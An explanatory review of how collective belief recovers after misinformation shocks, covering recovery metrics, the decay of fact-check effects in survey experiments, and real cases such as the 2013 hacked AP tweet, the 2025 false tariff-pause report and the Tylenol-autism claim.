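# Misinformation shocks and the recovery of collective belief

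## What a misinformation shock is and how recovery is measured

A misinformation shock is a sudden, time-limited rise in a group's exposure to a false claim. Examples include a rumour about contaminated water that spreads through a town over a weekend, or an invented quotation that reaches millions of voters days before an election. Psychologists, political scientists, economists and physicists have studied how far such shocks move the group's beliefs, how fast those beliefs recover, and why they sometimes don't. They usually track collective belief, the distribution of a belief across the group, and summarise it as the share of people who accept the true claim or as an average on a scale. The evidence comes from surveys, experiments, mathematical models and, more recently, populations of simulated people.

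### Misinformation, disinformation and shocks

Most writers distinguish misinformation from disinformation by what the person spreading the claim intends or knows. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of how countries regulate false information, defines misinformation as false or misleading material that people share without malicious intent, such as an urban legend, and disinformation as material created or spread to deceive. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) bases the distinction on knowledge, because people who spread disinformation know that it is false. Specialists still disagree about the definition of misinformation. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 misinformation researchers in which 43% defined it as "false and misleading information" and another 30% added that people spread it unintentionally.

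The sender's motive is usually invisible to the people who receive a claim, so it matters less for the study of recovery. *Persistence of Misinformation* (Zhou and Shen, 2025) more conveniently defines misinformation as information that is false by the best available evidence or that nobody can verify, whether or not anyone meant harm. Motive still matters in practice because a deliberate campaign can renew the exposure after the first wave, so the shock may not be over when researchers start to time the recovery.

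A shock also differs from steady exposure. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, by Roehner, Sornette and Andersen, takes this distinction from physics. It divides the outside forces on a society into a stream of small, noise-like disturbances and rare, strong shocks that last for much less time than the society takes to react. The reaction to a shock stands out from the background, so an observer can measure it as the gap between the disturbed system and an undisturbed one. Steady exposure doesn't allow this measurement. Suppose a group hears the same health myth every week and acceptance of the truth stays at 60% for years. New exposure and forgetting may be cancelling each other out, so an observer can't tell from the constant 60% how fast the group would recover if the myth stopped. Whether exposure counts as a shock also depends on how fast the belief changes. A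 month-long campaign is a shock to a belief that takes years to recover, but steady exposure for one that changes within a day.

### Exposure, sharing and belief

People who write about misinformation often conflate four quantities. Exposure is how many people encountered the claim, and how often. Sharing is how many passed it on. Private belief is what a person thinks is true, and publicly stated belief is what that person tells others, including interviewers.

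Exposure and sharing are the easiest to count, since they leave traces online. Many studies count links to unreliable websites, but *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation", criticises this practice because it misses whatever people pass on without a link. Sharing is also a poor guide to belief. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) reviews experiments that randomly assigned participants either to judge whether news posts were accurate or to say whether they would share them. Whether a headline was true strongly affected the accuracy judgements but had very little effect on willingness to share. Sharing depended much more on whether the headline suited the participant's politics, so people were willing to share some headlines that they could have recognised as false.

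A falling number of posts is therefore weak evidence that a group has recovered. Some models inspired by epidemics nonetheless count users as "recovered" once they disengage from a claim, whatever they now believe. In *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026), for example, a curve fitted to a social-media dataset peaks around day 150, with 6% of the population actively misinformed, and then declines as users move into this group.

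Stated belief is closer to private belief, though some people state beliefs they do not hold. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested how common this is by paying people for correct answers. Their 1,344 American participants judged 20 politically charged statements, half of them false, and tended to accept the ones that suited their side. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, with an equal penalty for a wrong one, cut this partisan gap by about a third. In a second study with different participants, stakes of $1.50 cut it by about a fifth. Between 66% and 78% of the gap remained, which suggests that most of these answers were sincere. The statements were new to the participants, however, and insincerity may be more common with well-known claims.

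Survey respondents who answer as a joke are another source of error. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged 2.5% of respondents as mischievous, compared with 21% and 22% in earlier work on conspiracy beliefs. If a shock appears to move belief by 30 points, an error of 2.5% hardly matters, but an error of 20% could produce most of the apparent shift.

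Researchers can reduce these problems by asking separate questions. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* asked participants to rate how reliable a post was, estimate what percentage of the public would find it reliable, and rate how likely they were to share it. How researchers code the answers also matters. *You must be myths-taken*, a study of COVID-19 myths in Singapore, offered "true", "false" and "do not know", and marked "do not know" as incorrect. Under that rule, a shock that leaves people unsure looks the same as one that convinces them.

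### The parts of a recovery curve

An invented example shows how to describe a recovery in numbers. Suppose that 70% of a town's residents accept, correctly, that the tap water is safe. A false report then spreads for a few days, and the share falls to 40%. Pollsters ask the same question over the next four months and get these results:

| Weeks since the low point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
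|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who accept the truth (%) | 40 | 47 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
| Points below 70% | 30 | 23 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The baseline is the level and trend that belief would have had without the shock, here a constant 70%. The peak shift is the largest distance from the baseline, here 30 points. The share stops moving at 64%, so the residual belief, the part of the shift that remains, is 6 points.

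The half-life of recovery is the time it takes for half of the peak shift to disappear. Half of the 30-point shift is 15 points, and the share has climbed that far from its low, to 55%, in week 3. On a graph, this is the point where the curve crosses 55%.

The half-life can also be defined as the time taken to reach half of the eventual recovery, which was 24 points for the town. That puts the mark at 52%, which the town reached in week 2. The two methods agree only when the residual is zero. Under the earlier definition, some recoveries have no half-life. For example, if the town had settled at 50%, it would never have made up half of its loss.

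A single half-life describes the whole curve only if each halving takes equally long, which is not always the case. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, downloads of a group of scientific papers jumped from just under one a day to several tens a day after a published interview, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.58, where t is the time since the interview. With this kind of decline, each halving ends 3.3 times as long after the interview as the one before. If the count halves between day 1 and day 3, it halves again by about day 11 and a third time by about day 36. A half-life measured early would therefore make this recovery look much faster than it was. Downloads measure attention, and belief may decay differently.

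A rebound is a new movement away from the baseline after a partial recovery. If the water report circulates again in week 20 and the share drops from 64% to 59%, the town has had a rebound of 5 points. A rebound can also happen without new exposure, when people forget the correction and their belief drifts back to where it was before. This is called belief regression. Economists sometimes use "rebound" in the opposite sense. *Pricing Catastrophe* (2026), a study of extreme political shocks, uses it to mean the recovery itself and finds no clear sign of a rapid one in household beliefs.

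Few experiments follow people long enough to measure recovery. Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, reviewed 759 studies from 2016 to 2022 that showed participants misinformation. About 78% of the studies measured belief, but fewer than 7% included any delay between exposure and measurement, and only two reported a delay of a month or more. In the water example, nearly all of these studies would have stopped in week 0. They provide much evidence about peak shifts but almost none about half-lives or residuals.

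### Why recovery needs a baseline

The residual of 6 points depends on the assumption that acceptance would have stayed at 70% without the false report. Suppose a similar town nearby never heard the report, and acceptance there rose from 70% to 74% over the same months. The residual would then be 10 points. If acceptance there had instead fallen to 66%, the residual would be 2 points.

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, measured how large this error can be. They built populations of 30 agents, simulated people whose statements a language model writes, and let them discuss eight claims while rival campaigns sent them messages. They also ran the same populations, with the same networks and starting attitudes, without any campaign. On a scale from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance), average opinion without campaigns drifted by as much as 0.15 in either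 direction, depending on the claim. On the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, drift made up about two fifths of the raw change under competing campaigns. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed that drift to the campaigns.

In a simulation, researchers can easily do a matched run without the false claim. In an experiment with people, they can randomly assign some participants to a control group that never sees it. After a real event, they need either a comparable group that the claim did not reach or enough earlier surveys to extend the old trend. Neither substitute is perfect. For example, a claim may have reached one town and missed another for a reason that also affects belief.

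### Return to the old belief and return to the truth

In the water example, the town was mostly right before the shock, so returning to the old belief also meant moving back towards the truth. But suppose only 30% of a group accept a true claim, a shock cuts the share to 15%, and it then returns to 30%. The residual is zero and the recovery is complete, yet 70% of the group still do not accept the claim. A good correction might raise the share to 45%, above the baseline. Researchers therefore need to measure both the distance from the baseline and the distance from full acceptance of the truth.

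People can also stop believing a false claim without learning the true one. The model in *How neighbourhood ideology shapes misinformation belief in densely tied social networks* (2026) divides people into those unaware of a claim, those who believe it, and those who know of it and reject it. The number of believers falls whether they forget the claim or come to reject it, but only those who reject it have learned that it is false. Similarly, in the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), language-model agents tried to work out the facts of a story while a deceiver misled them. Adding observers to the discussion made a false consensus less common, mainly because more groups ended up uncertain, but the groups got no better at finding the truth.

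### Correction lag, lock-in and path dependence

The half-life is measured from the peak of the shock, so it is poorly suited to groups that were wrong from the beginning or claims on which the evidence changed later. Three other measures cover these cases, and He, Feng and colleagues (2026) used all three on simulated populations in *Credibility Governance*.

Correction lag is the time between the truth becoming better supported by public evidence and the group accepting it. To calculate it, researchers choose a threshold τ that counts as acceptance, such as 60%. If t* is the moment when public evidence begins to favour the truth, and s(t) is the share of the group that supports the truth at time t, then

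correction lag = (first time t, at or after t*, when s(t) ≥ τ) − t*.

Suppose the evidence about the town's water was unclear until a laboratory published its tests in week 2. The first poll above 60% came in week 6, so the lag is 4 weeks. If the threshold is 65%, the group never reaches it, and the pollsters know only that the lag is longer than the 14 weeks they watched. Because the threshold affects the result, a study should fix it in advance.

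Lock-in means that a group keeps a false belief although the evidence now favours the true one. In simulations, a run counts as locked in if the false claim reaches the threshold within a set number of early rounds and support for the truth is still below the threshold at the end. The lock-in rate is the fraction of runs that meet both conditions, so 6 out of 20 is a rate of 30%. If the runs are too short, the rate overstates lock-in because it includes groups that would have recovered later. Real events happen only once, so outside simulations researchers would have to compare many towns, countries or claims to estimate the rate.

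Lock-in can also appear as hysteresis, a term from physics that here means a belief is harder to dislodge once established than it was to prevent. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found this in simulated populations. One way to measure it is to raise the social pressure on a group until a belief takes hold, then lower the pressure until the belief collapses. The gap between the two pressure levels measures how firmly the group has locked in.

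Path dependence means that outcomes depend on early accidents, such as who happened to speak first. Researchers measure it by running the same simulation many times from the same starting conditions, changing only the random noise, and calculating the variance of the final support for the truth. If ten runs all end between 62% and 66%, early accidents hardly matter. If five end at 10% and five at 90%, no run ends near the average of 50%, and the variance is 0.16 (a standard deviation of 40 percentage points).

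In theory, not every group is left with a residual. Nordio, Tarable and colleagues (2017), in *Belief Dynamics in Social Networks*, analysed a model in which each person is influenced by other people, random changes of mind and a fixed prior view. They proved that if everyone keeps at least some pull towards their prior view, the long-run distribution of beliefs is the same wherever the group starts. In this model, a brief shock that changes beliefs but not prior views would therefore leave no residual. For one to remain, the shock would have to change the prior views, or some people would have to lack any pull towards theirs.

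### Three influences on the speed of recovery

How fast a group recovers depends partly on what information its members can see and whose judgement counts. A truth signal is evidence that depends on how the world is, such as a laboratory test of the water. It can be noisy and often arrives late. A social signal is public information about what others believe or endorse, such as counts of likes and shares. After a shock, the social signal can work against recovery because it now includes the beliefs of people whom the false claim persuaded. A reputation weight is the influence given to a person's judgement based on their past record. Such weights can speed up a correction if people with good records notice the evidence first, but can slow it down if those people earned their standing by agreeing with the majority.

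## How a false belief and its correction fade in one person

When a false claim spreads through a group and is then corrected, people often forget the correction before they forget the claim. Someone can accept a fact-check and, a month later, have mostly returned to the old belief without hearing anything new. Psychologists have worked out much of how this happens, and political scientists have more recently used large survey experiments to measure how fast it happens.

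### Why a repeated claim feels true

A statement is easier to read the second time, and people tend to mistake that ease for a sign that the statement is true. Psychologists call the result the illusory truth effect. They first observed it with obscure trivia and later with marketing claims and news headlines, according to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment the paper describes, repeating false headlines in a Facebook format made them seem more accurate later, even when they were labeled as false during the repetition.

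Prior knowledge offers limited protection against repeated claims. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, about 90% of participants accepted that humans are changing the climate, yet a single repetition still made climate-sceptical claims seem truer to them. The effect shrinks or disappears when people consider whether a claim is true as they read it. Few people read a news feed that way, so a shock that repeats a claim many times can raise belief in it without adding evidence.

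### Why a retraction doesn't erase a claim

Suppose a resident of the town with the false water report reads that a factory leak has contaminated the supply, and a day later reads that there was no leak. A week later a friend asks why several neighbours fell ill, and the resident still mentions the water. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people go on reasoning from a claim after learning that it is false. In the usual experiment, participants read a story with a false detail, then a retraction, and then answer questions about the events. Some of their answers still rest on the false detail. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, studied the same effect with mock social media posts about fictional politicians.

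One explanation is that people build a causal account of events and dislike gaps in it. A retraction alone takes away their explanation for the neighbours' illness without replacing it. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, people often prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. A correction should therefore work better if it also gives the real cause, such as a stomach virus.

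Another explanation is that a correction doesn't overwrite the false claim, and both stay in memory. To reject the claim later, a person has to recollect that somebody showed it to be wrong, which takes much more effort than recognising the claim as familiar. As that recollection weakens, the claim still feels familiar but the reason to doubt it no longer comes to mind, which leads to belief regression.

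Wahlheim and colleagues tested this account with 351 Americans in one experiment and 369 in another. Each participant rated the accuracy of 24 true and 24 false headlines on a scale from 1 to 4, then saw corrections of 18 of the false ones. Some corrections repeated the false detail, labelled as false, some gave only the true detail, and some gave both in turn. Participants rated all the headlines again immediately, and once more after a week in one experiment or a month in the other. They also rated how sure they were that each headline had been corrected.

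Every correction format lowered belief immediately. By the follow-up, belief had risen again in every format, but it stayed below belief in uncorrected false headlines. Corrections that gave both details were the most effective at a week and at a month. Repeating the false detail with a label worked just as well at first, but its effect faded much more over the month. Participants saw the two-part corrections for 16 seconds and the others for 8, so extra reading time may account for some of the difference.

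Belief closely followed memory for the correction. Participants' belief stayed low when they were certain both times that they had seen a correction, and it returned to its original level when they were certain at first but not a month later. This is a correlation, and a headline that someone finds especially convincing may be both easier to believe and harder to remember as false.

### How fast fact-checks wear off

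The most extensive measurements come from Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*. They ran eight panel experiments, which survey the same people more than once, with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. They tested 21 false claims that were spreading widely, together with fact-checks from PolitiFact, a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. For each claim, participants were randomly assigned to see nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by the fact-check. Everyone then answered questions that placed their belief on a scale from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 100 (certain it is true).

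The misinformation raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points, and the fact-check lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both therefore ended up about 6 points below people who saw neither, probably because many participants had come across the claims before the experiment. At least a week later, 66% of this gap remained. The researchers asked about six of the claims a third time, more than two weeks after the start, and 50% remained. If the effect declined exponentially, 66% after a week would mean a half-life of about 12 days. Coppock and colleagues also cite two multi-country studies in which 40% and 39% of the effect of fact-checks remained after two weeks.

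*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two panel experiments with 6,983 American adults. In one, participants saw real political claims, some true and some false, with PolitiFact's verdicts, and rated their belief immediately and two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but the effects had largely faded within the two weeks. The researchers also found no durable belief echoes, which are effects that a false claim can still have after people have accepted its correction.

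Researchers who tested COVID-19 fact-checks in 2020 and 2021 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada found no lasting effect. They showed some people fact-checks of four false claims, such as that antibiotics can cure COVID-19, and showed a comparison group unrelated articles. Belief in the claims immediately fell by about 30% in the United States, 45% in Great Britain, and 16% to 19% in two Canadian samples. When the researchers surveyed the same people again, about five weeks later in the United States and eight weeks later in Great Britain, they could no longer detect a difference between the groups. The Canadians answered only one survey. Seeing the same fact-checks twice didn't strengthen their effect.

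Coppock and colleagues cite this as a contrary finding, but it fits their own measurements fairly well. With a half-life of 12 days, 13% of an effect would remain after five weeks and 4% after eight. The COVID-19 samples were large enough to rule out that more than about a quarter of the effect remained in the United States, or a third in Great Britain, but too small to rule out that 13% did.

Competing messages can make a correction fade even faster. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) randomly varied what Americans read about climate change in a four-wave panel whose last wave had 2,898 participants. Porter said in GW Today's *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* that the gains from science articles were fleeting and that opinion articles casting doubt on the science nearly eliminated them.

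Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, showed readers of an Irish news site two invented stories each about COVID-19, then explained in detail that the stories were false. When 1,547 of the readers took part again a week later, their average truthfulness rating for invented stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Every participant received the debriefing, so the study can't show how far belief would have fallen without it. Participants also gave low ratings to invented stories they had not seen before, averaging 22.1, compared with 18.9 for those already debunked. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from a general wariness, which people may not carry over to news outside the study.

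### Why some corrections last longer

Carnahan, Bergan and Lee (2021), in *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, corrected false beliefs about immigration in the United States and found effects that lasted four weeks. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which the effects of corrections had mostly faded within two weeks. Part of the disagreement is over whether an effect "lasts" if researchers can still detect it or only if most of it remains. If a fifth of an effect remains after four weeks, a sensitive experiment could still detect it, even though most of it has faded.

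*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the four days before the 2024 US presidential election. Conservative Republicans took a long course of about 24 modules on election fraud claims, with quizzes and small payments for correct answers, while a control group took an equally long course on the three branches of government. The election course raised general confidence in US elections by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 14.7 points among those who began below the midpoint. Two weeks later the gains were 3.6 and 4.5 points, only about a third of the original effect. That is a smaller share than in several of the experiments with short fact-checks, although the title describes the increase as durable.

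Intensive teaching therefore seems to have a larger lasting effect because its initial effect is larger, and there is little sign that the effect fades more slowly. Stagnaro and colleagues' estimate of the remaining effect is lower because they assumed that people who did not return had lost all of it. Donald Trump's victory between the two surveys may have lowered the estimate further by raising confidence in the control group too.

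| Correction | Time since correction | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks, 2020 US election | 1 week | 66% |
| Fact-checks, 2020 US election | more than 2 weeks | 50% |
| Fact-checks, two multi-country studies | 2 weeks | 39% and 40% |
| Long course on US elections | 2 weeks | about a third |
| Fact-checks of US politicians' claims | 2 weeks | little |
| Corrections on immigration | 4 weeks | still detectable |
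| COVID-19 fact-checks, United States | about 5 weeks | not detectable, at most a quarter |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, Great Britain | about 8 weeks | not detectable, at most a third |

The remaining differences could come from each experiment's setting. People heard about COVID-19 every day in 2020, and that news may have drowned out four short articles, whereas a correction about immigration may have had less news to compete with. Repetition may matter as well. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports the effects of climate advertisements 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after launch. In one comparison, the odds of holding an accurate belief about the speed of climate change were 2.25 times as high in the targeted group as in the control group, and this advantage held throughout. The researchers counted the days from the launch, so some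 people may have seen an advertisement several times, or shortly before a measurement. These were also quasi-experiments, which give weaker evidence than full random assignment.

### Corrections before, during and after exposure

A platform can warn people before they see a false headline, label it, or correct it afterwards. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, compared all three with 2,683 participants, who rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it, while a control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

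Tags shown after a headline reduced misjudgements by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown with it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased misjudgements by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Tags shown afterwards probably worked best because people who have just made a judgement treat the tag as feedback, which is easier to remember, especially when it is surprising. The results also suggest that people don't hold on to false claims mainly because they refuse to change their minds. If they did, warning them before they had formed a belief should have worked best.

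Tags shown after a headline worked better than tags shown alongside it, mostly because people rated true headlines as more accurate when a "true" tag followed them. For false headlines, the two worked about equally well, and only tags shown beforehand failed. For misinformation shocks, the result is therefore mainly evidence against bare advance warnings. The result may also be weaker outside the laboratory, where people scroll past headlines without forming a judgement that a tag could confirm or contradict.

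*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* similarly tested warnings shown before, during or after three false news items. The advance warning covered the headline until the participant clicked to acknowledge it. The warnings helped only briefly, and over time participants again tended to believe stories that suited their own side.

Fact-checkers can label only a small share of false posts, and seeing labels on some may lead readers to believe the rest, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Platforms try to cover more posts with crowd-written labels such as Community Notes on X, and users correct each other in replies.

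### Reminders and memory boosters

Advance warnings work better when they teach something. Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of the trick with a refutation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how long this protection lasts. Text and video versions could still work after a month, while protection from an online game faded sooner.

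Their text experiment used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused climate change. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80%. People who first read an inoculation message raised theirs from 85% to 92%, despite the petition. Their advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations on the first day, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. Another group read the inoculation message again on day 8, and its advantage on day 29 was 0.48. This booster clearly improved people's memory of the message but did not raise their motivation to resist misinformation, and the difference in belief between one dose and two was not statistically significant. In the game experiment, a booster game had no significant effect on day 29 either.

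In their other experiment, Chae and colleagues found that a much smaller reminder worked. Participants read fact-checks of two misleading campaign claims, one about Donald Trump's supposed plans for Medicare cuts and the other about Kamala Harris's supposed support for defunding the police. The researchers varied how long people waited before answering again, and randomly chose some to receive "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not repeat the fact-check. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect of the fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days, but people who received reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

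A reminder that contains no facts can only work if the facts are still in memory. Yonsei University's summary from Song's research group, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), argues that people mostly still remember the correction but think of it less readily. Wahlheim and colleagues' results point more towards real forgetting, since participants who were shown the headline and asked directly about the correction often failed to recognise it. The accounts may apply to different stages. A correction might first become hard to recall unprompted, when a reminder is enough, and later be forgotten so thoroughly that only repeating its content helps. That would suggest a simple reminder in the first week or two and a fuller correction after a month.

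### Do corrections backfire?

A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Researchers have proposed that this could happen because people defend beliefs tied to their politics, or because the correction makes the false claim more familiar by repeating it. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of the evidence, notes that several early studies reported cases of this, but that later research has cast doubt on the effect.

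Large experiments have found little support for the political version of the backfire effect. None of the fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues tested raised false belief, and they cite an earlier study of 63 issues in which corrections significantly improved accuracy on more than 96% and backfired on none. The source of the correction doesn't seem to change this. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), an experiment with 216 people, even openly partisan fact-checkers lowered belief in false claims without backfiring. Republicans in the election course also moved towards the evidence on a question that has become part of their party's identity.

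The familiarity version has slightly more support. Wahlheim and colleagues found that repeating a false detail, clearly labelled as false, lowered belief in it on average. But when participants failed to recognise that they had seen a correction, some formats left belief higher than at the start. For example, a month after corrections that only repeated the false detail, belief in these unrecognised cases was about 0.3 standard deviations above its starting level. These cases were not a random sample, and people may have overlooked corrections of the claims they found most plausible. The danger of repeating a claim to correct it therefore seems small, and smaller still if the correction also gives the true detail.

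### The decay of uncorrected beliefs

Researchers have followed many corrections over time but very few false beliefs that nobody corrected. The main reason is ethical. At the end of the first survey, Coppock and colleagues told participants who had seen misinformation that it was false and showed them the fact-checks, because they could not be sure these people would return and did not want to leave them misinformed. Greene and Murphy were reluctant to leave false health claims uncorrected during a pandemic. But they report that fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from a recent six-year period describe debriefing participants on the specific falsehoods. Many participants in other studies may therefore have left uncorrected, but hardly any researchers later asked what they still believed.

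In a rare test of how uncorrected false beliefs change, Wahlheim and colleagues showed each participant six false headlines without correcting them. Belief in these headlines did not fall over a week or a month. It rose by about 0.08 standard deviations in both experiments, at the margin of statistical significance. Participants had already rated the same headlines twice by then, so the repetition may have kept belief up.

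The missing measurement matters because very different futures can look the same after a week. In the 2020 election experiments, the misinformation added 4.3 points to false belief and the fact-check took away 10.5, so the average change relative to people who saw neither was

change in false belief = 4.3 × (share of the claim's effect left) − 10.5 × (share of the correction's effect left).

This gives a change of −6.2 on the first day and, with 66% of the gap left, about −4.1 after a week. If the effects of the claim and the correction both fade with a half-life of 12 days, the change shrinks towards zero and the person returns to the baseline. If instead the effect of the claim never fades and that of the correction has a half-life of 22 days, the change is again −4.1 after a week, but it reaches zero after about four weeks and then turns positive. After eight weeks the person's false belief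 is 2.5 points above the baseline and still rising towards a residual of 4.3. A follow-up after one week can't separate these two cases, but one after two months could, if the sample were large enough to detect a difference of two or three points.

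## What happened to public belief after real false claims

Belief has taken anywhere from a few minutes to several years to recover from false claims in the real world. Recovery has been fastest in stock markets, where prices reflect a false report almost instantly and investors can lose money by continuing to believe it. Surveys show the slowest recovery, with acceptance of some false claims about vaccines and elections hardly changing over months or years.

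### False headlines in financial markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. At 1:08 p.m. New York time, they posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12, and by 1:18 the index had regained all its losses. The drop therefore had a half-life of less than eight minutes.

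On 7 April 2025, a false report pushed share prices up instead. Donald Trump had announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners five days earlier, and shares had fallen steeply since. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered only that the president would decide. Czopek (2025) traced how the false report then spread in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*. At 10:11 a small account on X posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account with 850,000 followers repeated this two minutes later, presenters on the business channel CNBC discussed it, and Reuters published a story citing CNBC.

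The S&P 500 share index rose by nearly 6% between 10:08 and 10:18, and American shares gained $2.4 trillion, according to The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion rollercoaster*. At 10:33, 22 minutes after the first post, CNBC reported that the White House had denied the story. By 10:40, more than $2.2 trillion of the gain had disappeared. Some of the fall may have come before the denial, because prices peaked 15 minutes earlier and ForexLive, a market news site, had already warned that the source of the headline was unclear.

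Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise*, studied what happened in September 2008 when a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online and investors took it for news. The company's shares fell by as much as 76% in a few minutes before Nasdaq halted trading. They rebounded once investors learned of the mistake, but ended the day 11.2% below the previous close.

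Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the share price would have been without the false report from its usual relationship with the stock market, airline shares and oil prices. The shares regained about 85% of their fall on the first day, but after three trading sessions the price was still significantly below this estimate, and the gap closed only on the seventh day after the episode. Shares in four other large airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest and took about as long to recover. The economists tested whether thin trading, the financial crisis of that month or investors' dislike of uncertainty could explain the delay, and found no evidence for any of them.

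### Why a price is not a belief

A price recovery shows that people with money at stake have stopped acting on a false claim, but not how many people still believe it. A few well-informed investors can push a price back to its old level while everyone else is still worried. The Dow recovered by 1:18, but we can't tell from this how many readers of the tweet still thought someone had bombed the White House.

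Computer programs accounted for more than half of daily share trading in 2013, according to Dawn, and some of them counted the positive and negative words in news and tweets. A program could sell because "explosions" and "White House" appeared together, without anyone believing the tweet. Adam Sussman, a market researcher quoted by Dawn, thought that most professional investors would have looked for a second source before selling.

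Prices also combine how likely traders think a claim is with how much it would matter if true. Two days after the false headline, Trump did suspend many of the tariffs for 90 days, while raising those on China. The average stock rose about 8.3% that day, according to *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026). If a real pause was worth about 8%, the rise of nearly 6% on the false headline could mean that traders thought a pause was about 70% likely. This comparison is rough because the real announcement included higher tariffs on China and the two figures average shares differently.

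The real pause also shows that a return to the baseline does not always bring people closer to the truth. The White House correctly said that Hassett had not announced a pause, but anyone who took its denial to mean that no pause was coming was proved wrong within two days.

Traders also learn from prices, so prices act as a social signal. The market began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first post that Czopek found. The owner of the account with 850,000 followers told *The Wall Street Journal* that the headline had seemed credible "given the market movement", so the rise in prices helped to spread the claim.

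### A false health claim and its effect on behaviour

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), claiming that it raised their babies' risk of autism. Doctors and scientists quickly replied that the data did not support this. The false claim changed what pregnant patients received in American emergency rooms. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett tracked weekly orders for the drug and published their findings in *The Lancet* in March 2026, according to Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted*.

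Tylenol orders for pregnant emergency room patients fell by 10% in the months after the Trump administration linked the drug to autism, according to Michigan Public's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026). Orders for comparable women who weren't pregnant did not change, which makes it very likely that the claim caused the drop. EMARKETER's *Tylenol use dropped among pregnant women after Trump administration autism claims* reports that the decline began the day after the announcement, reached 20% in the third week, and was disappearing by December, about ten weeks after the claim.

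The effect on belief is harder to determine. KFF, an American health policy organisation, polled the public shortly after the announcement and found that 77% had heard the claim. Only 4% called it definitely true, 30% probably true, 30% probably false and 35% definitely false. Orders could therefore fall by 20% without most people being convinced. A woman who thinks the claim is probably false may still skip a painkiller to be safe, since the only consequence may be some discomfort. She may take it again months later because she has stopped thinking about the warning, without having changed her mind. A single poll taken after the announcement can't show how much belief had changed, or whether it has since changed back.

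### Surveys in which belief barely changed

The few surveys that repeat the same questions over time suggest that the public's belief in false claims changes much more slowly than its exposure to them. Johnson, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *iHeard STL*, enrolled 214 people in and around St. Louis, Missouri, between August 2021 and August 2022 and sent them a short survey every week. The share who had heard a false claim in the past seven days fell by 8.1% a week for the claim that masks are dangerous for children, 3.3% for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines were failing, 2.7% for the claim that the vaccine was more dangerous than the virus, and 2.6% for the claim that the drug ivermectin made vaccines unnecessary. Belief did not change significantly for any of the four.

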